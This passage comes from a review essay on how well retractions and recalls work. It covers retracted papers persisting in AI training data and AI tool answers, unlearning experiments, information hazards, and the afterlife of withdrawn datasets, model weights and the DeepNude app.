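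Two of the 88 publications had already been corrected, so the researchers wrote about the other 86, sending up to three emails for each. They randomly varied whether they wrote to one author or up to three, and whether they copied in the journal's editor. They received replies about 44 of the 86. Writing to up to three authors raised the reply rate from 40% to 62%, while copying in the editor made no significant difference. A year later, only nine publications had been corrected. Corrections were no more common when more people had received the email, or when the retracted trials mattered more to the findings.

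Because the researchers sent emails about all 86, the trial cannot show how many of the nine corrections would have happened anyway. It does show that readers will usually keep seeing a guideline's old conclusion even after its author answers an email about a retracted trial.

### Retracted papers in training data

Language models learn from huge collections of text that include retracted papers. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) searched one such collection, a public set of scientific papers called peS2o, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. The collection contained an estimated 12,229 of them, about a third, and nearly half of the retracted papers in health and biology. For 115 of a sample of 145 retracted papers (79%), nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

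Gracia wrote down the methods in advance and set a minimum accuracy for each step, typically 27 correct cases out of 30. Several steps fell short, including matching papers by title and year, which was correct in only 25 of the first 30 cases checked. Gracia kept the matching rule, checked 150 more cases, found 145 correct, and reduced the count of 12,651 raw matches accordingly.

This failure hardly affects the conclusion, since the first 30 cases alone would give an estimate of about 10,500 papers and all 180 would give just under 12,000. A more serious weakness is that a single AI model, Anthropic's Claude, did all the checking, and no person reviewed its decisions about the retracted papers.

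Gracia first tried to count later citations within peS2o, but this failed because the collection had dropped almost all the reference lists. Only 3 of 3,001 papers checked still had one, and only 19 of 30 cases passed the accuracy check. Gracia then looked up a random sample of 400 papers retracted at least two years earlier in OpenAlex, an open index of research, which listed 397 of them. Of these, 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The median was one such citation per paper, and one paper received 637 of the 2,210 such citations.

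Gracia also tried to find out how the citing articles had used the retracted papers. This step also failed its check because it confirmed only 24 of 32 citations and needed at least 28, mainly because publishers' websites blocked the AI reader. None of the 24 mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. The sample is too small and patchy to give a rate. OpenAlex had flagged 392 of the 397 papers as retracted, so the information was freely available, but these citing authors had either not seen it or not passed it on.

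A retracted paper in the training data doesn't necessarily change a model's answers. Gracia tested for a similar effect using errors in EU laws that the EU later corrected. A model trained on a legal collection full of the uncorrected texts preferred the wrong version in 53.0% of cases. The general model it was built from did so in 54.6%, so training on the legal collection had not increased the preference for the errors.

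### What models know, and whether they can forget

Language models that cannot look anything up rarely recognize retracted papers. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 papers retracted before October 2023 and asked whether each had been retracted. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B missed 82% of the retractions, Google's Gemma 3 missed 84%, and DeepSeek R1 missed 88%. The papers had attracted a lot of attention on social media, so their retractions should have been easier to identify than ordinary ones.

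The models' answers did reflect some information about retractions. They identified 12% to 18% of retracted papers, but wrongly reported a retraction in only 28 of about 48,800 answers about the titles and abstracts of sound papers. The models also tended to identify the same retracted papers. When they missed a retraction, their explanation was often that the title and abstract contained no sign of one. This suggests that they mostly checked the text they were given for a label.

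A developer could try to train a model to forget a retracted claim, which researchers call unlearning. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested several unlearning methods on two small open models. One dataset contained 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. They wrote several questions about each claim and divided the questions into two sets. They trained a model to stop giving the expected answers to one set, then tested it on both. A model that had forgotten the claim should do badly on both sets.

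The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers before and after unlearning in four of the runs on retracted papers. Gradient difference trains the model away from the unwanted answers while training it to keep others. Negative preference optimization uses the unwanted answers as examples of bad responses, and the version used here also trained the model to keep other knowledge.

| Model and method | Questions used in unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | Questions on related papers, which it should still answer | General knowledge test |
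|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, gradient difference, first set | 88 → 45 | 85 → 78 | 87 → 86 | 59 → 59 |
| OLMo, gradient difference, second set | 85 → 44 | 88 → 55 | 87 → 68 | 59 → 56 |
| Llama, gradient difference, first set | 85 → 68 | 76 → 75 | 84 → 85 | 65 → 65 |
| Llama, negative preference optimization, first set | 85 → 33 | 76 → 13 | 84 → 66 | 65 → 51 |

In two of these runs, the model lost some answers but still reproduced the claim when the question was worded differently. In the other two, the forgetting spread to the reworded questions, but the model also lost knowledge it was supposed to keep. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress particular wordings. Their models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and other kinds of unlearning might do better. Even a method that worked would not change copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

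### What online lookup changes

A model with web access can check whether a paper has been retracted, but it doesn't always do so. Tay chose a 2020 paper whose retraction had attracted almost no attention and asked several AI research tools about its topic. The "deep research" modes of OpenAI's and Google's chatbots, which search the open web, found a Retraction Watch post and reported the retraction. Ai2 Scholar QA, which answers from academic papers, summarized the study without a warning. The tool had done well on a famous retraction, perhaps because other papers discussed it. Another tool, Undermind, caught the little-noticed retraction because the title in its database included the word "RETRACTED", and missed the famous one when that word was absent.

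Larger tests also found many failures. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) asked nine free AI tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. The first question was a general request for research on the paper's topic, and the last asked why the journal had retracted the paper. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight of the papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are marketed for research, did not answer all five correctly for any paper.

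Asking about a paper's conclusion doesn't reliably bring up its retraction either. In *AI misuse of retracted literature* (2025), Yao, Gu and colleagues took the conclusion of each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked three chatbots which study had reached it. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 47 of them. Grok 3 based 69 on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 32. DeepSeek based only one answer on a retracted paper, mostly because it invented references in 82 of its answers.

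Uploading a PDF can bypass the lookup. Tay gave several tools a retracted paper to summarize, and none gave an unprompted warning, even when the PDF had "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages.

All these tests used 2025 versions of the tools, and some companies have since improved them. Consensus has added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources, according to an MIT Technology Review article excerpted by beSpacific. But the problem still existed in October 2026. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. ChatGPT recommended a paper retracted in 2017 as the most relevant study and did not mention the retraction. One question cannot show how common such answers are, but nine years was plenty of time for the notice to reach the databases.

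### What makes a notice work better

A label works best when it is part of the record that software reads. Thelwall's set of supposedly sound papers accidentally included three retracted ones with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. Given the full text, the three models identified them correctly in eight of nine answers. The sample is tiny, but the rate for unlabelled papers was much lower, at 12% to 18%.

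Gracia found a similar effect with corrections to EU law. Five models were shown the original and corrected versions of a passage side by side and asked which one applied. Without labels, they chose correctly 53% of the time, which is close to chance. When each version carried its date and a label saying which was the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time. The labels nearly stated the answer, so this shows only that models can use a clear label in the prompt. Gracia did not test whether adding labels to training data would help.

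AI search tools also have to keep the retraction label at every step between the database and the answer. Tay found tools that marked a paper as retracted in their search results and then summarized it without the warning. He recommends that AI search tools leave out retracted papers by default and use an uploaded PDF's identifier to check whether the paper has been retracted. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) proposes that tests of AI systems for scientific research measure how well they handle retractions, because a system cannot discount a retracted paper if nothing it reads mentions the retraction.

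A prompt retraction notice can prevent more citations. It can also reach readers before they save the PDF or include the study in a review, and developers before their next training run. If a paper is retracted after a model's training data was collected, the model's answers won't reflect the retraction unless it looks the paper up.

Direct alerts probably need to be better timed than the emails in the two trials. A warning from a reference manager or a journal's submission system arrives while an author can still remove the citation, although neither trial tested such warnings. For published reviews and guidelines, Avenell and colleagues recommend marking the review until its authors have dealt with the retracted trials. Readers would then see a warning even if the authors never replied.

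## Whether the evidence on flawed papers applies to dangerous ones

The studies of retraction cannot tell anyone how much a recall would reduce the misuse of a dangerous artifact. They measured how scientists treat papers that may be wrong, and a misuser wants something that works. Somebody who uses those studies to predict the effect of a recall is relying on an argument like this:

1. Retraction only partly reduces citation.
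2. Citation is a fair measure of use.
3. Recalling a dangerous artifact works in the same way as retracting a flawed paper.
4. Recalling a dangerous artifact will therefore only partly reduce its misuse.

The retraction studies support the claim about citation, but the other two premises have serious problems. The conclusion may well be true anyway, because people keep the copies they already have, but the percentages from medicine don't apply to it.

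### Citation as a measure of use

*On the shoulders of fallen giants* (Woo and Walsh, 2024) examined 2,123 retracted papers and the 94,871 articles that cited them. On average, between 38% and 44% of the citations came after the retraction. These late citations were more likely to come from authors in distant fields, especially when the retracted paper had appeared in a high-status journal. Woo and Walsh suspect that some of these authors trusted the journal's reputation and cited the paper without reading it closely, or at all.

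Citation counts may overstate how much scientists still use retracted papers. They can also understate how much scientists use a work. Woo and Walsh describe an older study in which a large share of the works that had contributed significantly to a topic were not cited for it.

People who misuse research rarely cite anything. They also have to understand a method and get it to work before they can do harm with it, whereas an author can cite a paper without opening it. Such careless citation probably accounts for some of the citations that retracted papers still receive, but it has no counterpart in misuse.

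### What a danger warning tells people

A retraction usually gives readers a reason to stop using a paper, because its results may be false. Among the retracted papers that Gracia matched to a collection of AI training data, the most common reasons in the notices were errors or unreliable results (27%) and manipulated peer review or paper mills, which sell fake papers (22%).

A warning that a paper is dangerous implies that its result is true. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, a term biosecurity researchers use for the risk that spreading true information may cause harm or help somebody to cause it. A warning can suggest to somebody who wants to cause harm that the paper is worth using. Lewis and colleagues give the example of al-Qaeda, which began its biological weapons program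 because of American concern about bioterrorism.

Papers retracted for reasons other than error offer a rough test of whether the reason for a retraction affects later citations. In *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016), Shuai, Moulinier and colleagues divided each retracted paper's citations after retraction by its citations before. The median ratio was 0.5, compared with 1.12 for similar papers from the same journals. It was also 0.5 whether papers were retracted for honest error, for plagiarism, or for breaking rules, such as submitting a paper without a co-author's approval. Only papers with falsified or fabricated data had a lower median, 0.33.

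If scientists stopped citing papers only because they no longer believed the results, notices for plagiarism should have reduced citations less than notices for error, since a copied result may be correct. The equal ratios suggest that a notice can discourage citation even when it doesn't show that the result is wrong, which is mildly encouraging for hazard recalls.

There are other explanations, though. A scientist can cite the original work instead of the plagiarized version. Many people also take plagiarism as a sign that the result is wrong. In *Enable people to identify science news based on retracted articles* (2023), 22 of 44 participants thought plagiarism invalidated a paper's claim, 13 thought it did not, and 9 were unsure. A scientist who cites a known plagiarist may also look careless, which a misuser doesn't need to worry about.

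The comparison with retraction works better when an artifact is dangerous because it is faulty. A hospital that learns its diagnostic model misses tumors will want to stop using it, as a doctor will want to stop relying on a retracted trial. The comparison works worst when the artifact does exactly what a misuser wants, because the misuser will want to keep using it.

### Ideas, code and weights

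Readers cannot unlearn an idea. Lewis and colleagues recount that in September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta about his work on whether bird flu could spread between mammals. A US advisory board later recommended against publishing his paper and a similar one by another team. By then the audience in Malta knew about his result. Journals published both papers in 2012.

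An idea also survives rough copying. A competent person can work from an explanation of a paper's method in a review or a lecture, so suppressing the idea would mean suppressing every account of it. A description of model weights is useless without the several billion numbers themselves, so a recall only has to deal with copies and derivatives. That is still very hard, but an investigator at least knows what to look for.

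Code and weights also save people work, and a successful recall forces anyone who didn't get a copy in time to do that work themselves. How much this matters depends on how skilled they are. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) analyzed when publishing AI research makes misuse more likely. They point out that people with very little skill cannot apply a published result, while the most capable could have discovered it themselves. Those who gain most are in between, in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone".

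Let a be the chance that a person can apply a result once someone publishes it, and d the chance that they would have obtained it anyway. If the two are independent, the person's gain from publication is roughly

a(1 − d)

In an example with invented numbers, a novice with a = 0.05 and d = 0 gains 0.05. A competent engineer with a = 0.6 and d = 0.1 gains 0.54. A leading expert with a = 1 and d = 0.9 gains only 0.1.

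Withdrawing code but leaving the paper online mostly stops less skilled people, because experts can rebuild the program from the paper. Withdrawing weights mostly stops people who cannot afford to train a model. AI coding tools have improved greatly since 2020 and can now do much of the work of turning a paper into a program, so withdrawing code alone probably achieves less than it did then.

In some fields, having a model's weights saves laboratory work as well as computing costs. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) describes biological models that increasingly predict results researchers previously needed experiments to obtain. Someone who loses access to such a model may have to run those experiments, which takes equipment and training. Removing data is less dependable than removing access to the model. Campbell, Herington and White (2026), in *Censoring chemical data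 to mitigate dual use risk*, found that leaving sensitive data out of a training set did not prevent a model from extrapolating to it.

### Research that people withdrew or withheld

There are very few documented cases of anyone withdrawing published research because it was dangerous. The closest evidence comes from material withdrawn for other reasons and from details that researchers never released.

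In March 2020, researchers at Wuhan University deposited partial genetic sequences from early Covid-19 patients in the Sequence Read Archive, a public database run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH removed them that June at the researchers' request. The biologist Jesse Bloom reports in *The Data are Insufficient to Confidently Root the SARS-CoV-2 Phylogenetic Tree* (2025) that the researchers and the Chinese government gave incompatible explanations for the request, and neither explanation was that the data were dangerous.

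Bloom discovered the deletion because a table in another paper listed files that he could not find in the archive. As he describes in *Recovery of Deleted Deep Sequencing Data Sheds More Light* (2021), he noticed that the archive also stored files on Google's cloud service, at addresses that followed a simple pattern. He put the deleted files' numbers into that pattern and downloaded 97 of the 99 files he wanted. After he posted a preprint, other people found copies of the remaining two that somebody had downloaded before the deletion.

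For about a year, then, hardly anyone seems to have noticed that the data existed, and one curious person with a web browser got nearly all of it back. Much of the information had been public the whole time. The Wuhan researchers had listed the mutations in a table in the chemistry journal *Small*, where, Bloom writes, everyone appears to have overlooked them. Someone deleting the files for safety would presumably have cleared the cloud copies too, but could not have reached the earlier downloads or the printed table. (Débarre and Hensel (2025), in *A Critical Reexamination of Recovered SARS-CoV-2 Sequencing Data*, dispute what Bloom inferred about the start of the pandemic. That dispute doesn't change how he recovered the files.)

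Researchers can avoid the problem of copies by never releasing the details. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2022) reported that an AI model for designing drugs could also propose toxic molecules. The researchers made none of the molecules, and they published the result as a warning while withholding operational details, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026). They could not have given the warning without revealing the basic idea. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) publicized one author's work as a "wake-up call" for drug companies.

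Some critics doubted that the idea of repurposing drug-discovery AI to make chemical weapons gave anyone much help. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the threat unreasonable and said the world already had enough chemical weapons. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* quotes Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense researcher at George Mason University, who said that past weapons programs have repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that AI could still speed up the process. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, withholding or recalling such details reduces the risk only slightly, because a misuser's main difficulties are practical.

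In December 2026, governments faced a similar choice over encryption. US agencies announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies did not explain the discoveries and saw no immediate and widespread threat. The next day, a senior British official confirmed that there was a new and valid discovery but refused to identify the algorithms (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

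Attackers can learn even from these brief statements that there is something to find. But the US National Security Agency was asking the operators of sensitive government networks to replace their encryption faster, and it could hardly do that without giving a reason. Anyone recalling a dangerous artifact has a similar problem when the people at risk need to protect themselves, because warning them can also alert attackers.

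No clear public case has emerged of an author or journal withdrawing an AI paper because its contents were dangerous. Rao and colleagues found that 1.3% of machine learning papers and 1.5% of computer vision papers on arXiv had been withdrawn, for much the same mix of reasons as in other subjects. Danger was not among the stated reasons, though a few of the papers withdrawn without a stated reason could have been withdrawn because they were dangerous.

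One prominent dispute over an AI-related preprint was about quality. In *Assuring an accurate research record*, MIT said it had no confidence in the research and asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn, because the author had not followed MIT's direction to request a withdrawal.

### Speed and compliance

Recalling a dangerous release can be much faster than retracting a flawed paper, which typically takes about two years. A developer who spots a danger can delete the file within hours, before most of its eventual users have a copy. The retraction studies include few cases nearly that fast, so they may underestimate how well a very quick recall can work.

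Law-abiding institutions may also take a safety warning more seriously than a retraction, because ignoring it risks an accident and perhaps a lawsuit rather than just embarrassment. During the dispute over Fouchier's work, a moratorium halted similar influenza research. This evidence is only suggestive, and there seems to be no study comparing how institutions respond to safety warnings and retractions.

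Compliance can do harm when the people who comply are the ones who would have worked on defenses. Lewis and colleagues describe how researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013 and, with the journal's agreement, withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin seemed to work against it. This also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories later received samples, their results contradicted the claims about how different the toxin was and how poorly existing antitoxins worked. The researchers had tried to act responsibly, but their caution probably delayed the discovery that the toxin was less dangerous than it had appeared.

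### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

A recall takes an artifact away from defenders as well as attackers, so it makes people safer only if attackers would have gained more than defenders from continued access. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about the decision to publish, but much of their reasoning applies to recalls too.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) considers how likely attackers are to obtain the knowledge without the publication, and whether they could use it. It considers the same factors for defenders, along with whether a good defense exists, how many people would work on one, and how hard it would be to put in place. For software flaws, these factors often favor publication. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have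 a good chance of finding the flaw themselves. Computer security researchers therefore tend to publish flaws after giving the software's maker time to fix them.

In other fields a fix may be expensive or may not exist. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in master-key systems, where one key opens every door in a building. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks by hand. Encryption can be replaced, but new encryption will not protect data that adversaries have already collected. The National Security Agency warns, in an announcement quoted by Schneier (2026) in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

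Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often harder to defend against than a software flaw, because it exploits ordinary social life. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone, and no patch will stop people from trusting a voice they know. Software that detects AI output can help, but attackers can adapt to it. One team built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that researchers could study the threat. Articles that got past Grover's detector were harder to detect afterwards unless the team retrained the detector on many of them. Detecting fake voices could also mean monitoring people's calls and wrongly flagging some genuine ones.

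Large technology companies often have to provide the defenses, and they employ many AI researchers who could make the relevant discoveries themselves, while few attackers could. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more to help misuse than to prevent it in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often than in computer security. They don't consider the wider benefits of open research, which may still justify publishing.

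Some researchers objected in 2019 when OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of its language model GPT-2. Rowan Zellers of the Grover team argued that malicious actors could easily build their own models and that defenders needed to study such models. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, said researchers needed access to guard against misuse. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was futile.

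Shevlane and Dafoe reply that even if some governments could build a model themselves, many other attackers have less talent and computing power, and a decision should take every kind of attacker into account. They also think researchers should disregard the chance that another group will soon publish the same thing, and ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. That is reasonable advice for setting norms, but anyone estimating the effect of a single recall has to consider that chance, because withdrawing a model will prevent very little once students have published an equivalent.

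Recalling an artifact can harm defenders less than never publishing it, because the release has already warned them. In 2001, an Australian team reported that a modified mouse virus had killed vaccinated mice. Lewis and colleagues report that some experts thought the paper was useful because it prompted work on drugs against smallpox, a related virus. Removing the paper later would not have stopped that work. A recall harms defenders more when they need the artifact itself, for instance to train a detector, though the developer can still give it to them privately. For a time, the Grover team gave its larger model only to researchers who asked by email.

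## Withdrawing datasets and code

When creators withdraw a dataset, researchers often keep using its data for years, mostly through modified versions published by others. There is much less evidence about code. Copies of DeepNude, an app that made fake nude images, spread within days of its withdrawal, but nobody seems to have measured how many people used them.

### What a withdrawal leaves behind

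A dataset's creators can withdraw it by deleting the files and the download page, but anyone with a copy can put it back online. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) reports that MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of face photographs, appeared on a file-sharing site less than two months after Microsoft withdrew it.

When the owner of a public GitHub project deletes it, its forks, which are copies under other accounts, remain. Many programs are also available from package registries, online libraries from which other software installs code automatically. The author has to remove the code from each registry separately, and some registries restrict deletion because removing a package can break other people's programs.

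Derivatives are a bigger problem for datasets. Researchers crop images, correct labels or add new ones, and publish the result under another name. They also train models on the data. A trained model doesn't need its training data to run, so it still works after the dataset is deleted.

### Two withdrawn datasets that researchers kept using

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) contains the most detailed count of use after withdrawal. It covers MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, a set of videos recorded on Duke University's campus for testing software that follows people from one camera to another. The creators of both datasets withdrew them in April 2019, after an investigation criticized how they had collected the data. The paper also covers Labeled Faces in the Wild, which was still available, with only a disclaimer about commercial use added to its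 website in 2019.

For each withdrawn dataset, Peng and colleagues read about 20% of the papers that cited it or a known derivative, and recorded which ones had used the data. They also searched for surviving copies. The last row of the table multiplies their sample counts by five to give a rough total.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset still available somewhere | Yes | None found |
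| Available derivatives containing original images | 5 | 2 |
| GitHub projects offering models trained on the data | 20 | None found |
| Uses in papers from 2020, in the sample | 54 | 73 |
| Uses in papers from 2020, rough total | 270 | 365 |

The true totals may be higher, because Peng and colleagues had no way to find every derivative and did not count use outside published research. In a blog post about the project, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, they had already found at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its withdrawal, many of them at the field's most prestigious conferences. (The post dates the withdrawal to June 2019.)

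The DukeMTMC result is more surprising because its creators seem to have succeeded in removing the original, yet papers used the data at least as often as MS-Celeb-1M. Most researchers had never needed the original because they used a derivative called DukeMTMC-ReID, which contains cropped images for testing whether software can recognize the same person in different pictures. Deleting the original therefore did little to change q, the share of would-be users who get the data some other way.

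These counts leave open whether the withdrawals reduced use. The sample contained 114 papers that used DukeMTMC data in any year, so a large part of the recorded use came after the withdrawal, but use might have grown even faster if the dataset had stayed online. Labeled Faces in the Wild is a poor control because it dates from 2007 and was already an established test. Nobody seems to have compared the withdrawn datasets with better-matched ones.

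Researchers also had a reason to keep using these datasets that a misuser would not have. Both were benchmarks, standard tests for comparing methods, so a researcher who switched to another dataset could no longer compare a new method directly with older published results. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes reusing the datasets from earlier papers as the default in machine learning. Such researchers publish under their own names and need reviewers' approval, so a clear rule could probably stop many of them, but it would not stop someone who wanted the data for covert surveillance.

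When the MS-Celeb-1M website was taken down, the dataset's license, which banned people from distributing the data or its derivatives, disappeared too. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub projects offering models trained on the data, and only three carried the original restriction to non-commercial research. Many of the others may have dropped the restriction before the withdrawal, but afterwards new users could not easily check the original terms.

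### What creators told their users

Luccioni and colleagues compared six datasets that their creators had withdrawn or partly withdrawn.

| Dataset | Criticism | What the creators did | Explanation they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Offensive labels on pictures of people | Removed over 600,000 images in 2019 and blurred faces in 2021 | Published an analysis of the labels |
| Tiny Images | Slurs and offensive images | Took it offline in 2020 | Posted a letter giving the reason and asking people to delete their copies |
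| MS-Celeb-1M | Photographs of private individuals, collected without consent | Deleted it in 2019 | Nothing on the website; told a newspaper that the research challenge was over |
| DukeMTMC | Collection broke research-ethics requirements | Deleted it in 2019 | Nothing on the website; an author apologized in the student newspaper |
| MegaFace | Possible breach of an Illinois privacy law | Stopped distributing it | Said the project had met its goals and upkeep was a burden |
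| HRT Transgender | Use of YouTube videos without their makers' consent | Removed it from the research group's website | Nothing on the website; told a reporter that access had ended three years earlier |

Only the creators of Tiny Images told people to stop using the data. Someone who found the MS-Celeb-1M page missing could reasonably have thought that the server was down or the project had ended. Peng and colleagues also criticize the lack of a clear statement, and suspect that it contributed to continued use.

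A clear statement did not end the use of Tiny Images either. Luccioni and colleagues list it among the withdrawn datasets that people still widely circulated and used. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular datasets based on it, also stayed in use, and nobody had systematically checked whether they shared its problems. The letter may have reduced use somewhat, but there is no count of papers using Tiny Images to compare with those for the other datasets.

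According to *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), the leading computer-vision conferences CVPR and ICCV now caution researchers against using retracted data. The paper lists MS-Celeb-1M and the face dataset VGGFace2 as unavailable from their original sources, but adds that people often redistribute such datasets online.

Researchers still use the withdrawn datasets. *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion* (2025) ran experiments on VGGFace2. *How Private is Private?* (2026) used MegaFace and a derivative of MS-Celeb-1M, while acknowledging concerns about how Microsoft collected the original images. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) describes MegaFace as publicly available and VGGFace2 as an optimal choice for training. These examples don't show whether use is falling, which would require a newer count like that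 of Peng and colleagues.

The first two of those papers are about protecting privacy. One is about making models forget people's faces, and the other tests methods of disguising faces in images. A complete recall would have made the data unavailable for this research too.

### LAION-5B and the models trained on it

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with their captions. A nonprofit called LAION compiled it for research, but companies also used it to train image generators. On December 19, 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to known or likely child sexual abuse images. LAION (2024) says that as soon as it learned of the report, it took down the dataset and every derivative it could reach. It also urged people who had copies to delete them or remove the suspect links.

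LAION complained that it learned of the findings from a journalist only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Earlier notice would have let LAION withdraw the dataset before the report drew attention to it.

LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on August 30, 2024. It used digital fingerprints of known abuse images, supplied by child-protection organizations, to find and remove 2,236 suspect links without opening any of them. It also gave people who already had the dataset a way to clean their copies without learning which links were suspect. This is a useful precedent for other recalls, because a public list of what to delete could lead misusers to the harmful material.

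The dataset contained only links to images on other websites. LAION estimates that about 1,200 of the 2,236 links were already dead, probably because child-protection organizations had got the images removed. An old copy of the list can therefore become less harmful over time even if nobody tracks it down. This doesn't happen with copies of a dataset that contains the images themselves.

People are using the replacement. In June 2026, Hugging Face listed 4,269 downloads of one part of the cleaned dataset over the previous month, even though users had to share their contact details and accept conditions. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) built a new dataset from the replacement. But people can download the new version without deleting the old one, and no public count shows how many have deleted it.

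Cleaning the dataset also did not change the models that developers had already trained. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), the makers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B. The Stanford report, quoted in PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), recommended that developers stop distributing image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible.

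Eight months later, in August 2024, the company Runway deleted an older version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face. The Stanford report had identified that version as the most popular model for generating explicit images. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway called the deletion a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained. A Berkeley researcher had asked the company days earlier why the model was still public. Thiel praised LAION's work on the dataset and said the next step was to withdraw the remaining "tainted models".

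Some models trained on the original data are still online, and their records can be misleading. The dataset's old address on Hugging Face now leads to the cleaned version, and in June 2026 that version's page listed several Idefics models as trained on it. But their developers had last updated them in October 2023, ten months before the cleaned version existed, so the models must have been trained on the original.

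The risk from a trained model depends on what it does. Idefics models produce text, so they cannot generate abusive images. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) warns, however, that even models that don't generate images can retain training examples that somebody might partly reconstruct. The only certain remedy is to withdraw the model or train it again from clean data, which for a large model is expensive. (US regulators have occasionally made companies delete models as well as data.)

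A more recent case gives some idea of how many users of a dataset depend on models trained on it. In *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, reports that it found nearly 680 known or suspected images of abuse or other harmful material involving minors in NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images for training software to detect nudity. The dataset had been on a file-sharing site since June 2019, and the identified images were no longer available there after the charity sent a removal notice. More than 250 academic works had cited the dataset, used it, or used a model trained on it. Of the 50 works the charity reviewed, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the model.

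Removing the images therefore deprived some of the reviewed projects of data but left more than twice as many with a working tool. Leaving the model available may be acceptable, because withdrawing it could also do harm. The model detects explicit images, and some people use such software to keep them off websites. Those responsible for a dataset need to decide separately whether to withdraw each model trained on it.

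### DeepNude

The DeepNude app turned photographs of clothed women into fake nude images. Its makers withdrew it on June 27, 2019, after press coverage and a public outcry. Poynter (2019) reports that it had been available for about four days. The makers said they had launched it several months earlier and greatly underestimated demand, according to Inquirer's *'DeepNude' app for 'undressing' women shut down after flak* (2019). Poynter may therefore be counting from when the app became widely known.

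The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019) reports that by July 2, people were sharing cracked copies and developers were trying to reconstruct the source code from the finished program. GitHub banned the copies on its site, but others kept spreading elsewhere. A blog post by the technology company Cisco dates GitHub's removal of the source code to July 9, twelve days after the makers' announcement, which left ample time for anyone interested to download it.

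Withdrawal can also remove the only version with safeguards. DeepNude's makers had put a watermark or a "FAKE" stamp on its images, and people who built their own versions had no reason to keep either, so the copies may have been worse than the original.

The withdrawal quite possibly reduced use for a while, since many people who would have bought an app from a website won't install a cracked program from a stranger. The makers expected some copying, but they did stop selling the app themselves. Thalen, in *GitHub bans copies of 'DeepNude' app that undresses women in photos*, quotes them as saying, "we don't want to be the ones to sell it."

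In the longer run, new tools mattered more than copies of DeepNude. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that DeepNude had over 95,000 active users. It describes a much larger market today, with a multi-million-dollar business in "nudifier" apps and tens of thousands of modified image models designed to make such pictures, mostly of women. Most of this growth came from better image generators and continuing demand, and it would probably have happened even if every copy had disappeared. Withdrawing one program can delay the abuse, but other developers can meet the same demand with different code.

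### What a good withdrawal includes

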